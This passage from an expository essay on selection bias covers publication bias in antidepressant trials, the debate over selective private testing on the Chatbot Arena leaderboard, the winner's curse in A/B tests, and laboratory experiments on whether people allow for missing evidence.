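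Designing for the rule can change an experiment a great deal. In one of the paper's simulations, a manufacturer inspects a batch of goods, destroying the items it tests, before a sceptical customer decides whether to accept the batch. The customer suspects four of the batch's 16 zones and wants to be 80% sure that the batch is good. Under a plan that ignored the customer's views, the manufacturer stopped testing once it was satisfied, and the customer accepted fewer than 1% of batches. The plan that took those views into account put 96% of its first five inspections in the four suspect zones, and its average loss was 36% lower than that of the best alternative.

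The customer benefits in this example because the manufacturer's loss counts bad decisions as well as wasted goods. But the method works for any loss, so a manufacturer who cared only about sales could use it to find the inspections most likely to persuade the customer to accept a bad batch.

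## Results reported only when they are favourable

A manufacturer that wants to win over a sceptical customer can plan its inspections with that aim, or it can inspect first and report only the favourable results. Readers of scientific journals are in much the same position as that customer. According to *Publication Bias (The "File-Drawer Problem") in Scientific Inference*, publication bias exists if a study's chance of being published depends on its results. The psychologist Robert Rosenthal called this the file drawer problem in 1979 (Sparks, 2009, *Prying Open the File Drawer*). In his worst case, journals contain only the 5% of studies that find an effect by chance, and the other 95% stay in researchers' drawers.

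### Antidepressants in the regulator's file and in the journals

Readers can rarely see unpublished results, but the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can. A drug company has to register every trial it intends to use in an application to sell a drug, name the main outcome and the method of analysis beforehand, and hand over the results. In *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, Turner, Matthews, Rosenthal and colleagues (2008) compared the FDA's records on 12 antidepressants, covering 74 trials and 12,564 patients, with what medical journals had published.

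| FDA's judgement of the trial | Trials | Published, in agreement with the FDA | Published as positive, against the FDA | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 3 | 11 | 22 |
| Total | 74 | 40 | 11 | 23 |

The FDA judged 38 of the 74 trials of these drugs (51%) to be positive, but 48 of the 51 published trials (94%) appeared positive. Someone who read only the journals might therefore infer that the drugs almost always beat a placebo. In the 11 trials recast as positive, the drug had not done significantly better on the main outcome named in advance. Nine of the articles left that result out, and two gave it less prominence than a favourable one.

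Turner and colleagues measured each drug's effect as the difference between the drug and placebo groups, divided by the standard deviation. The average was 0.31 in the FDA's file and 0.41 in the journals, 32% higher. The average for the published trials alone was 0.37 using the FDA's figures. So the missing trials account for roughly 0.06 of the inflation, and the write-up of the published trials accounts for the other 0.04.

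If scores are normally distributed, an effect of 0.31 means that the average patient on the drug does better than about 62% of patients on placebo, and an effect of 0.41 means 66%. The drugs as a group still beat placebo, so a doctor who thought the benefit well worth the side effects would prescribe them on either figure. The error matters to a doctor who thinks the benefit and the side effects are almost equally important. It matters more when choosing between drugs, because the inflation ranged from 11% for one to 69% for another.

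Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022), in *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, repeated the comparison for 30 trials of four newer antidepressants. The FDA judged half of them positive, and all 15 appeared in journals as positive. Of the other 15, companies published seven openly (47%, compared with 11% for the older drugs), never published six, and published two only as part of a pooled analysis that reported a positive result. The average effect was 0.24 in the FDA's file and 0.29 in the journals, an inflation of 0.05, compared with 0.10 for the older drugs. The inflation disappeared when the researchers counted only doses that the FDA had clearly approved, but those are the doses that did well in trials, so there were few unfavourable results to leave out.

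### Publication as a probability

Let $z$ be a study's estimate divided by its standard error, let $\theta$ be the true effect in the same units, and let $p(z)$ be the chance that a study with result $z$ gets published. Andrews and Kasy (2017), in *Identification of and correction for publication bias*, write the distribution of published results as

$$f_{\text{published}}(z \mid \theta) = \frac{p(z)}{E[p(Z) \mid \theta]}\; f(z \mid \theta).$$

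Survey statisticians use the same formula for sampled payrolls, with selection by the agency in place of publication. The denominator is the overall chance that a study of an effect of size $\theta$ gets published.

Suppose that journals publish every result that is significant at the 5% level (with $z$ above 1.96 or below −1.96) and a tenth of the others. If the true effect is zero, 34% of published studies are significant, compared with 5% of all studies. If the true effect is one standard error, the published estimates average 1.9 standard errors, nearly twice the true effect.

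Andrews and Kasy correct a published estimate by finding the true effect for which half of published results would fall above that estimate and half below. Under the rule just described, a published $z$ of 2.2 is corrected to 1.1. The usual 95% interval runs from 0.2 to 4.2, while the corrected one runs from −0.4 to 3.8 and so includes zero. A $z$ of 5 or more needs almost no correction, because a study with a result that strong would nearly always have been published.

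A Bayesian can ignore $p(z)$ if each study has its own true effect and her prior describes the effects in all the studies that researchers carry out. $p(z)$ depends only on a result she can see, so it cancels from her posterior, as the stopping rule did for the coin. A prior taken from the published literature, where large effects are too common, will mislead her. And if all the studies measure the same effect, as trials of one drug do, the missing ones are also evidence about it, and she has to allow for them.

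### Working out the rule from what was published

Andrews and Kasy give two ways to estimate $p(z)$. One uses replications, in which researchers repeat a published experiment on new subjects. Suppose researchers carry out 1,000 studies and repeat each one at the same size. If 150 pairs have a significant original and an insignificant repeat, about 150 should have the reverse, because the two studies in a pair differ only in their order. If journals publish every significant original but only a tenth of the insignificant ones, readers will see 150 pairs of the first kind and about 15 of the second. The ratio of 10 to 1 shows how much journals favour significant results. The method works only if replicators report their results whatever they find.

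The other way to detect selective reporting uses only the original studies. Results from small studies should scatter more widely than those from large ones, around the same average. Small studies need a big estimate to reach significance, so if their insignificant results are missing, selection has removed them. This assumes that small and large studies measure effects of the same typical size, which could fail if researchers plan large studies where they expect small effects.

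Colin Camerer and colleagues replicated 18 laboratory experiments from two leading economics journals. Using these replications, Andrews and Kasy estimated that an insignificant result was 2.9% as likely to be published as a significant one. Their estimate from the original results alone was 3.8%. After they corrected for this selective publication, 12 of the 18 confidence intervals included zero, compared with two before. Using replications in psychology, they also estimated that significant results were over 30 times as likely to be published as insignificant ones.

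The ratio of 30 is uncertain. With only 18 experiments, the 2.9% has a standard error of 2.7 points, so a ratio of 12 would also fit. Camerer's team also chose the most important significant finding in each paper to replicate, so the estimate reflects their selection as well as that of authors and journals. The correction is still right for someone reading headline findings, as most readers do.

Selection can depend on a result's direction as well as its significance. In studies of the minimum wage, Andrews and Kasy found that results showing a significant loss of jobs were about three times as likely to be published as insignificant ones, so a government that averaged the published estimates would overestimate job losses. They advise against responding with a stricter cut-off for publication, because it would distort the literature in a different way and require different corrections.

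Selective reporting can also be hard to detect. Analysts often check for it with a funnel plot, which plots each study's estimate against its precision and should be symmetrical if no studies are missing. *Adjustment for reporting bias in network meta-analysis of antidepressant trials* reports that funnel plots of the published trials showed no visible asymmetry for any of the 12 drugs. A likely reason is that the unpublished trials were about as large as the published ones, with a median of 146 patients against 153, so the missing trials were not concentrated among the small ones.

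### The best of 27 chatbots

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, is a website where people type a prompt, get answers from two anonymous AI models and vote for the better one. A statistical model turns the votes into a score for each AI model. An AI model that leads another by 100 points wins about 64% of their contests. AI companies advertise a high place on the leaderboard, and journalists report it.

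Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, examined data on 2 million contests. They found that a company could enter many unreleased variants of a model under false names and publish only its preferred variant's score. Meta tested 27 variants shortly before releasing its Llama 4 models in April 2025, and Google tested 10 in the first three months of the year.

Suppose a company tests $N$ equally good variants whose scores have independent, normally distributed errors. Luck alone then lifts the best score by the average of the largest error. The chance that all $N$ errors are below $t$ standard errors is $\Phi(t)^N$, where $\Phi(t)$ is the chance for one of them, and the average follows from that distribution. With $n$ votes between well-matched models, the standard error in the share of wins is about $0.5/\sqrt{n}$, and one percentage point of wins corresponds to about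 7 points of score. The standard error of the score is therefore about 11 points after 1,000 votes and 6.3 after 3,000.

| Equally good variants tested | Average lift of the best, in standard errors | Lift after 1,000 votes each | Lift after 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 points | 4 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 17 points | 10 points |
| 27 | 2.00 | 22 points | 13 points |
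| 50 | 2.25 | 25 points | 14 points |

Using a simulation, Singh and colleagues claimed much larger gains, about 50 points from 20 variants in one place and about 100 points from 10 in another. They also entered the same model twice on the real leaderboard as an experiment. It scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four models from other companies or laboratories between the two scores. Two different variants of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059.

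LMArena's operators objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the simulated gain depends on how widely the variants' scores spread, and that Singh and colleagues had picked the spread arbitrarily. They estimated the effect of testing at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking to zero as new votes come in. They attributed the difference between the two scores for the same model to ordinary statistical noise, since the confidence intervals overlap. They also said that any company could test as many variants as capacity allowed, and that this policy had been public since March 2024.

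The operators' estimate that luck adds 11 points is close to the 14 in the table. A gain of 11 points would make a model appear to win 52% of its contests against an equal opponent. A gain of 50 points from 20 variants implies that the variants' scores have a standard deviation of about 27 points. After 3,000 votes, random error would explain only about 5% of that variance, so about 3 of the 50 points would be luck. The other 47 would come from finding a variant that voters prefer, which is a legitimate use of testing.

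But a few points can change the order of a crowded leaderboard, as when four models ranked between two identical entries. When a company picks its best score, it benefits from the same noise that the operators cite. Even a real gain is unfair if one company chooses from 27 candidates and another, perhaps with better models on average, enters one. Singh and colleagues found no private tests by academic laboratories. They never saw the private variants' scores, however, so Meta's 27 variants are evidence of how much opportunity it had to gain from selection, but not of how much it gained.

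New votes remove the bias more slowly than the operators suggest in their reply. If the score pools old and new votes, an 11-point lift from the first 3,000 votes is still 6.6 points after 2,000 new votes and falls to 1 point only after about 30,000. Counting only the votes cast after release would remove the bias immediately.

Both sides have a stake. Many of the researchers work for Cohere, an AI company that competes on the leaderboard. Arena has become a business, and its paid evaluation service had reached \$100 million in annualised revenue by June 2026, according to *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026).

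### What Arena has changed

Meta's leading entry had a separate problem. In a statement that Willison (2025) quotes, the operators said it was a version customised to please voters, and that Meta should have made this clearer. People who downloaded Llama 4 got a different model, so the score would have misled them even if luck had not raised it.

Arena's policy, updated in April 2026, now addresses this by requiring a company to confirm in writing that the model it tested is the one it intends to release. If the model is not public within two weeks of the score, or the public version differs from the one tested, Arena removes the model until it can test the public version.

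The operators have dealt with luck mainly by labelling scores. If a company had tested more than 10 variants in parallel, LMArena's *Leaderboard Policy* of 2025 marked the model's score "provisional" until it had 2,000 new votes. According to LMArena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the site broadened the rule in September 2025, tagging any model tested anonymously and then released as "preliminary".

Singh and colleagues had asked for more, including permanent publication of every private score and a public limit on the number of variants each company could test at once, such as three. In their 2025 reply, the operators said their policy had always been to publish results only for publicly available models. LMArena's *Celebrating Community Impact* reports over 300 pre-release tests alongside more than 400 public models, but that total does not show how many attempts lie behind a particular score.

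### When a selected result is worth more than a random one

A reader who knew the number of attempts could allow for it. If 27 equally good variants had 3,000 votes each, she would subtract 13 points from the best score. Her corrected estimate would be more precise than if the company had entered a single variant. In *Strategic Sample Selection*, Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2021) work out when this happens by comparing an evaluator who sees one random result with an evaluator who sees the highest of $k$ results and knows $k$. An examiner faces the same choice when deciding whether to set one question or let the student pick one from ten.

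Taking the highest of $k$ results biases it upward and also changes how much it varies. Somebody who knows $k$ can subtract the bias, so selection helps her if the highest result varies less than a single one and hurts her if it varies more. Which happens depends on how often the random error produces very high values. If the errors follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long right tail, the highest of $k$ results has exactly the same spread as one result, and selection makes no difference. Selection helps if extreme high values are rarer than that, as with the normal distribution, and hurts if they are more common, as with the exponential distribution. Formally, if $F$ is the cumulative distribution of the error, selection helps when $\log(-\log F)$ is concave and hurts when it is convex.

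For normal errors, the highest of ten results is on average 1.54 standard deviations too high, but its standard deviation is only 0.59 times that of a single result. After subtracting the 1.54, it is about as precise as the average of three random results. One lucky attempt can easily produce a high score, but the best of ten is rarely very low or very high, so it gives a good deal of information about all ten.

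Suppose a treatment either has no effect or has an effect of one standard deviation, and a regulator approves it if the result she sees is above a cut-off.

| What the regulator sees | Cut-off | Chance of approving a useless treatment | Chance of approving an effective one |
|---|---|---|---|
| One random result | 1.64 | 5% | 26% |
| The best of ten, which she takes for a random result | 1.64 | 40% | 95% |
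| The best of ten, which she knows to be the best of ten | 2.57 | 5% | 45% |
| One result from a journal that prints only results above 1.96 | 3.02 | 5% | 13% |
| The average of all ten results | 0.52 | 5% | 94% |

The third row shows the benefit of selection. At the same rate of false approvals, the regulator approves an effective treatment 45% of the time instead of 26%. With exponential errors of the same standard deviation, the chance would fall slightly, from 13.6% to 13.1%.

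The row for the journal shows why the result should do little to reassure readers of medical research. Di Tillio and colleagues find that, with normal errors, an evaluator benefits from seeing the best of a known number of results but is harmed when all results below a threshold are withheld. If she sees the best of ten, she knows that the other nine are lower. A published result above 1.96 does not reveal how many studies fell below that threshold. Choosing the best chatbot from a known number of variants is the helpful kind of selection, and leaving unfavourable studies unpublished is closer to the harmful kind.

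The benefit of selection also depends on knowing the number $k$. In an earlier version of the work, Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2018) found that uncertainty about $k$ tends to harm the evaluator, though a selected result can still be better than a random one. They also found that selection can help an evaluator who is unaware of it, if she was very reluctant to approve anything.

For example, suppose useless and effective treatments are equally common, and approving a useless one does 12 times as much harm as missing an effective one. The regulator should then approve a treatment only if a single random result is above 3. If she sees only the best of ten results without knowing it, she approves 12 more of every thousand useless treatments and 183 more of every thousand effective ones. The 12 mistakes do as much harm as missing about 145 effective treatments, so the selective reporting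 does more good than harm. But if a false approval does only three times as much harm as a missed effective treatment, her cut-off is 1.64. Seeing the best of ten then leads her to approve 351 more useless treatments and 691 more effective ones, which does clearly more harm than good.

### What disclosure and registration achieve

The last row of the table shows the benefit of full disclosure. A regulator who sees all ten results detects 94% of effective treatments, twice as many as one who sees only the best result and corrects for the selection.

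In theory, companies might disclose everything without being forced to. Suppose readers know that a company has run ten tests and could prove the result of each. If it publishes only the best result, they will assume that the others were as bad as possible. The company then does better by publishing the second best as well, and so on down to the worst. Economists call this unraveling. It depends on readers knowing that there were ten tests. It also depends on their being suspicious of unreported results, which laboratory experiments have tested.

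A register of trials shows how many studies went unpublished, even if it contains no results. Suppose a journal prints only the ten trials of a drug that were significant at the 5% level. If ten trials were registered, the drug almost certainly works. If 200 were registered, chance alone would produce about ten significant results even if the drug did nothing, which is Rosenthal's worst case. Andrews and Kasy distinguish these situations formally. Each unpublished study that readers know about multiplies the likelihood by the probability that a study would go unpublished.

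Registering a trial's main outcome in advance also stops researchers from recasting the trial, provided that somebody compares the article with the register entry. In 2004 the editors of leading medical journals announced that they would require registration, and a 2007 US law required companies to register trials and post basic results. Turner and colleagues think these changes probably explain much of the improvement in the newer antidepressant trials, but note that lawsuits and publicity might have caused it anyway. Enforcement has been weak. By their account, over \$5 billion in fines under the 2007 law had gone uncollected, and many journals still published unregistered trials. They see more promise in Registered Reports, for which a journal reviews a study's plan and, before anybody has the results, decides whether to publish the study. Over 300 journals offered this by late 2021, but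 few of them were major medical journals.

Reading evidence takes time and money, so an evaluator should not always want full disclosure. Di Tillio and colleagues show that with normal errors she may do better to commit to looking at a fixed number of results. The company then has a reason to run extra tests at its own expense to find a better result to show, and she benefits from those tests without having to read them all.

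### Correcting for the winner's curse

A decision-maker can also mislead herself. Suppose a shop tests two versions of a web page. Version A would lead 10% of visitors to buy something and version B 9%, but in the experiment the rates happen to be 9.5% and 9.8%. The shop picks B and expects 9.8%. This is an example of the winner's curse, in which an option chosen for its high estimate tends to be overestimated.

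Statisticians have proposed many corrections. Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, ask which of them help with which decision. They separate three quantities that the shop might care about. The estimate is 0.8 points above the true rate for B, which they call the selective winner's curse. It is 0.2 points below the true rate for the best version, so the global winner's curse is −0.2. And the shop loses 1 point by choosing B instead of A, which is its regret. The three always satisfy

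$$\text{selective} - \text{global} = \text{regret},$$

here $0.8 - (-0.2) = 1$. With regret held constant, a correction that moves one of the other two moves the other by the same amount.

If the shop only has to choose a version, it should use the uncorrected averages. Regret depends on which version the shop chooses, not on that version's estimated value, and the uncorrected averages use all the data to make the choice. Cross-fitting, a common correction, picks the winner with one part of the data and estimates its value with the rest. This removes from the estimate the luck that helped the version win, but leaves less data for the choice.

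Correcting the winner's estimate matters when the shop has to weigh the winner's value against a cost. Suppose the shop tests ten new versions against an existing page whose rate it knows well, none of the ten is any better, and each estimate has a standard error of 0.5 points. The version with the highest estimate will appear 0.77 points better on average. If switching costs as much as a gain of 0.5 points would bring in, a shop that relies on the uncorrected estimate will often pay to switch and gain nothing.

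No single correction was best in all of Berman and colleagues' simulations. When the versions were equally good, cross-fitting had the least bias. When they differed by 0.8 standard deviations, the uncorrected estimate was best, because the better version wins so reliably that luck hardly affects the choice. For differences in between, cross-fitting was best for estimating the value of the chosen version, and a method that estimates the bias by resampling the data was best for estimating the value of the truly best version. The shop does not know the true difference when it chooses a method, so this advice is hard to follow without a good guess at that difference.

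Corrections can also make decisions worse. Most add noise to the estimate, so the corrected interval may include zero, and a shop that wants to be confident of an improvement before it switches may then reject a version that would have paid for itself. Berman and colleagues propose a procedure that adapts to how close the versions are, and in their simulations its intervals contained the true value about as often as they should in every setting.

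The advice to choose by uncorrected estimates assumes that selection has affected all the options alike. It would be wrong for a leaderboard on which one score is the best of 27 attempts and the next is a single attempt, because the first has an advantage of about 13 points. It would also have been wrong for the antidepressants, because the published trials overstated the effect of mirtazapine by 0.22 and that of controlled-release paroxetine by only 0.03. A doctor who compared the two using those trials would have given mirtazapine an undeserved advantage of 0.19, more than half the average effect of the drugs.

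## Laboratory experiments on whether people allow for missing evidence

Doctors who read only the published antidepressant trials could hardly allow for the missing ones, because they did not know which trials were missing or why. In a laboratory, an experimenter can tell people exactly how the evidence is selected, check that they understand, and compare their answers with the correct one. Many people still commit selection neglect.

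### Six numbers, some of them hidden

Enke (2020), in *What You See Is All There Is*, paid volunteers at the University of Bonn to estimate the average of six numbers. A computer drew each number at random from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150. Each participant saw one of the six and guessed whether the average of all six was above or below 100. The computer then showed every remaining number on the same side of 100 as the guess. If there were fewer than three of these, it added numbers from the other side to make three. Participants had to answer questions about this rule correctly before they could start.

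In one round the numbers were 150, 110, 150, 110, 90 and 50. A participant who saw a 150 and guessed "above" then saw the other three numbers above 100. The two hidden numbers had to be below 100, so each was 70 on average. The best estimate was therefore (520 + 70 + 70)/6 = 110, while the average of the visible numbers was 130. A control group had the same information, but the computer displayed a 70 in place of each hidden number. The median answer was 110 in the control group and 120 in the main group.

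Enke scored each answer from 0, for the correct estimate, to 1, for the plain average of the visible numbers. An answer of 120 in this round scores 0.5, and the main group's average over all rounds was 0.49. Most participants did not make half the correction, though. Of 224 participants in three versions of the task, about a third were close to the correct rule, and 51 (23%) ignored the hidden numbers completely or almost completely. The others were in between or followed no stable rule. Among participants who followed a stable rule, 87% were at exactly 0 or 1.

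Neglecting the hidden numbers lowered expected earnings from the estimates to €6.33 in the main group, compared with €10.32 in the control group. Enke paid everybody for accuracy but did not vary the amount, so it is unclear whether higher stakes would have helped. One group first made six practice estimates and learned the true average and their earnings after each round, but neglected the hidden numbers as much as before. In an earlier version of the experiment, participants saw two other people's estimates but mostly kept their own.

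### Failing to notice and failing to compute

People might ignore the hidden numbers because they never think of them, or they might think of them but be unable to work out what the numbers imply. Enke tried to separate these explanations with three further treatments.

In the first, the computer drew eight numbers and hid four at random. Participants had no selection to correct for and only had to count each hidden number as 100, its average value. If the visible four averaged 120, the correct estimate was 110. Participants neglected the hidden numbers about as much as in the main experiment, so difficulty in reasoning about selection cannot fully explain the neglect.

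The second treatment made the arithmetic harder without making the hidden numbers harder to infer. In both versions, every number below 100 was 70. Numbers above 100 were always 130 in the simple version, but could be 104, 114, 128, 136, 148 or 150 in the complex version. Scores were 0.2 to 0.3 higher in the complex version. The harder arithmetic seems to have made people more likely to forget the missing 70s.

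The third treatment added an on-screen hint to pay attention to the numbers the computer had not shown. The median score fell from 0.50 to 0.10 and the average from 0.50 to 0.30. The hint may have done more than remind people of the hidden numbers, since it also suggested that they mattered to the answer. But most participants could do the calculation once they thought of it. When Enke asked for the average of a set of numbers that were all above 100, or all below, almost 80% answered correctly.

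Failing to notice therefore seems to be the larger problem in this task, though some people evidently noticed and still did not correct fully. This could differ in other settings, because Enke deliberately made the correction easy and notes that it is likely to be much harder in real life.

### The correct answer to a wrong model

A person who averages the visible evidence may be reasoning perfectly well from a false assumption. Cao and Sun (2026), in *Countervailing Curation*, prove this for a reader whose prior belief about some quantity is centred on $a_0$ and who treats each visible item $X_i$ as a measurement of that quantity with a normally distributed error. The reader also believes that which items are visible has nothing to do with the true value or with the items themselves. The best estimate by Bayes' rule is then exactly

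$$\frac{\eta\, a_0 + \sum_{\text{visible}} v_i X_i}{\eta + \sum_{\text{visible}} v_i},$$

where $\eta$ is the weight on the prior and $v_i$ the weight on item $i$. In Rubin's terms, the reader takes the collection process to be ignorable and leaves out the selection factor.

This model accounts for only part of what Enke's participants did. Someone who remembers that two numbers are hidden but thinks the computer hid them at random sets $a_0$ to 100, $\eta$ to 2 and each $v_i$ to 1, and gets (200 + 520)/6 = 120. Setting $\eta$ to zero gives the plain average of 130, which also ignores the fact that the numbers average 100 to begin with. The median answer in that round was 120, but a median can easily fall between two groups, so it may not show how participants reasoned. The treatment with random hiding is a better test, because a person who assumed random hiding and remembered the hidden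 numbers would have answered correctly. Neglect was just as common there, so many participants must have been using a simpler model with no hidden numbers in it.

Complete neglect is an extreme case. Cao and Sun cite experiments by Ginger Zhe Jin and colleagues (2021) and Agata Farina and colleagues (2026), in which people were suspicious when somebody withheld evidence, but not suspicious enough. The unraveling that would lead companies to disclose everything can therefore stop before it is complete.

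### Learning from one's own choices

Enke's participants knew the selection rule and saw a new set of numbers each time. Esponda and Vespa (2018), in *Endogenous sample selection*, asked whether people can learn through long experience to correct for selection when their own choices partly determine what they see.

In each of 100 rounds, a participant and two computers voted for one of two projects, and the majority decided. Project A paid 5 if it was good and 1 if it was bad. Project B paid a known amount that changed from round to round. Participants found out whether A was good only if the majority chose it. They knew that the computers assessed A and sometimes made mistakes, but not how often.

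In fact A was good a quarter of the time. The computers always recommended a good A, and each recommended a bad one a third of the time. A good A therefore always went ahead. A bad A went ahead if both computers were wrong (1 chance in 9), or if exactly one was (4 in 9) and the participant also voted for A. For a participant who votes for A half the time, bad projects go ahead in

$$\tfrac34\left(\tfrac19 + \tfrac12 \times \tfrac49\right) = \tfrac14$$

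of all rounds, as often as good ones. Half of the projects that the participant sees are then good, which makes A look worth 3 on average. Somebody who believes this, and does not mind risk, votes for A whenever B pays less than 3, which is about half the time. The mistake therefore keeps producing the evidence that supports it.

The best strategy is always to vote for B, because a participant's vote matters only if the computers disagree, and they disagree only if A is bad. Participants could discover this without knowing the computers' error rates, by looking back at the rounds in which their vote had been decisive and seeing that A was bad in every one.

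| | Computers recommend at random | Computers recognise good projects |
|---|---|---|
| Best cut-off (vote for A if B pays less), for someone indifferent to risk | 2 | 1 |
| Cut-off for someone who ignores selection | 2 | 3 |
| Average cut-off that participants settled on | 1.90 | 2.29 |
| Share of good projects among those participants saw | 25% | 56% |
| Average belief about how often A is good | 31% | 48% |
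| Average belief about how often A is good when one's own vote is decisive | 28% | 45% (truth: 0%) |

The selection moved participants in the wrong direction, and only three of the 66 who faced it explained the right strategy afterwards. But their errors were smaller than complete neglect of the selection predicts. Esponda and Vespa estimate that the typical participant gave four to five times as much weight to rounds in which their vote had been decisive as to other rounds, apparently without understanding why the decisive rounds were special. Those were only a third of all rounds, so the extra weight did not help much.

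Low stakes may explain some of the failure, because a participant who ignored selection still earned about 94% of the best possible payoff. But the group with random computers had similarly weak incentives and did fairly well. Participants still neglected selection after gaining experience, because nearly all of that experience came from the biased sample.

People also fail to allow for missing evidence when they learn from others. In an investment game in *Everyday Econometricians* (Barron, Huck and Jehiel, 2024), this selection neglect was worse when the other players were more sophisticated and milder when the players' information was more alike. Sophistication probably made it worse because good investors avoid bad projects, so the results that others see look better.

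### A researcher who chooses what to reveal

*Persuasion Bias in Science* (Degan, Li and Xie, 2019) reports a simplified test of the theory of strategic selection, run at CIRANO, a research centre in Montreal. Unlike the computers in the experiments above, a person in this one had an interest in misleading others.

A project consists of two bins of 50 balls. Each bin is entirely red or entirely blue, with equal probability, and each red ball is worth a point. One participant, the researcher, picks a bin to reveal. Another, the evaluator, sees its colour and can then give up a known sum (10, 40 or 70 points) to receive the value of both bins. The researcher earns money only if the evaluator accepts. In the first half of the session, the researcher picks blindly. In the second half, the researcher learns the colour of one bin and can then reveal that bin if it is red or the other if it is blue.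 Human researchers followed this strategy 84% of the time.

If the researcher always does this, a blue bin means that both bins are blue and the project is worth nothing. A red bin appears whenever at least one of the two is red, and the project is then worth 67 points on average, compared with 75 after a blind pick. The evaluator's best decision changes in two cases, from accepting after a blind pick to rejecting after an informed one.

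| | Blue bin, cost 10 | Red bin, cost 70 |
|---|---|---|
| Average value after a blind pick | 25 | 75 |
| Average value after an informed pick | 0 | 67 |
| Accepted from a human researcher: blind, then informed | 60%, then 43% | 51%, then 46% |
| Accepted from a computer researcher: blind, then informed | 88%, then 37% | 65%, then 46% |

Evaluators became more cautious, but in these two cases the change was statistically significant only when a computer played the researcher and always followed the strategy. Uncertainty about what a human researcher would do probably explains part of the difference. Some of the apparent neglect was also harmless, because human researchers followed the strategy only 84% of the time. A blue bin was therefore worth about 12 points on average, more than the 10 that evaluators paid for it. With the computer, paying 10 was always a mistake, but evaluators still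 did so more than a third of the time.

When the evaluator's cost was 70 points, informed picks made evaluators worse off and researchers better off. When it was 40 points, both sides gained. Evaluators who took a red bin at face value then lost nothing, because any project with a red bin is worth at least 50 points and accepting it was always right.

### When people adjust

Psychologists who study how people generalize from examples have found that people are more sensitive to how the examples were selected. In 2019 Brett Hayes, Danielle Navarro and colleagues published four experiments in which people saw examples of one kind of animal, such as small birds, that all had an unfamiliar property, and then judged whether other kinds of animal had it too. The researchers told some participants that they had picked the examples for being small birds, and told others that they had picked them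 for having the property. Both groups saw the same examples, but the second group was less willing to extend the property to other animals.

This is the right direction, because the strength of the evidence depends on how the animals were chosen, as it did with the black raven. Suppose small and large birds are equally common, and the question is whether all birds have the property or only small ones. If somebody picks five animals because they have the property, all five will be small birds if only small birds have it, but there is only a 1 in 32 chance of this if all birds do. If somebody looks only at small birds, all five will have the property in either case, so they provide no evidence about large birds.

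Enke's participants had all passed a test on the rule, so knowing it cannot explain why these people responded differently. A more plausible explanation is the question they were asked. Someone asked about large birds has to think about the animals missing from the sample, and may then wonder why they are missing, whereas someone asked for an average can calculate one from the visible numbers alone. None of these studies compared the two tasks directly, but Enke's hint also worked by drawing attention to what was missing. The psychologists' participants also had an easier task, because they only had to move their judgments in the right direction, while Enke's had to reach the right number.

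The timing of the explanation may also matter. Keith Ransom, Hayes and colleagues reported in 2022 that explaining how the examples were chosen changed people's generalizations when the explanation came before the examples, but not when it came after.

### From volunteers to professionals

None of these experiments tested professionals who interpret selected evidence, such as drug regulators or loan officers. Professionals have more training, and in Enke's data participants with better school grades neglected missing evidence less. But professionals seldom know the selection rule, and their experience may be selected too. In an example from Esponda and Vespa, readers who advise film studios on screenplays know how the films the studios made turned out, but not how the rejected screenplays would have done.

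The volunteers were a selected sample. List (2026) argues that letting people choose whether to enter an experiment creates the same mathematical bias as letting them choose their treatment. For example, if the people who sign up for laboratory sessions are the ones who respond best to hints, Enke's estimate is right for them but too high for everyone else. List recommends natural field experiments, in which people go about their usual business without knowing they are in an experiment. Where that is impossible, he proposes that researchers change how they report their results.

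An institution can also arrange the evidence so that people who ignore selection still reach the right answer. In an example from Cao and Sun, a fifth of the available observations have the value 9 and the rest have the value 4, so the average is 5. One advocate wants a high decision and shows only 9s, and the other wants a low one and shows only 4s. If a court requires equal numbers of observations from each, the average of what it hears is 6.5. Suppose it instead gives each side the same number of slots, assigns each slot to a particular observation before anybody knows its value, and leaves a slot empty if the advocate withholds the observation. The first advocate fills a fifth of the slots and the second fills four-fifths, so a court that averages what it sees gets 5. This works because both sides draw on the same kind of evidence. If one side's evidence tends to be more extreme, that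 side should get fewer slots, and the right number can depend on the fact the court is trying to establish.
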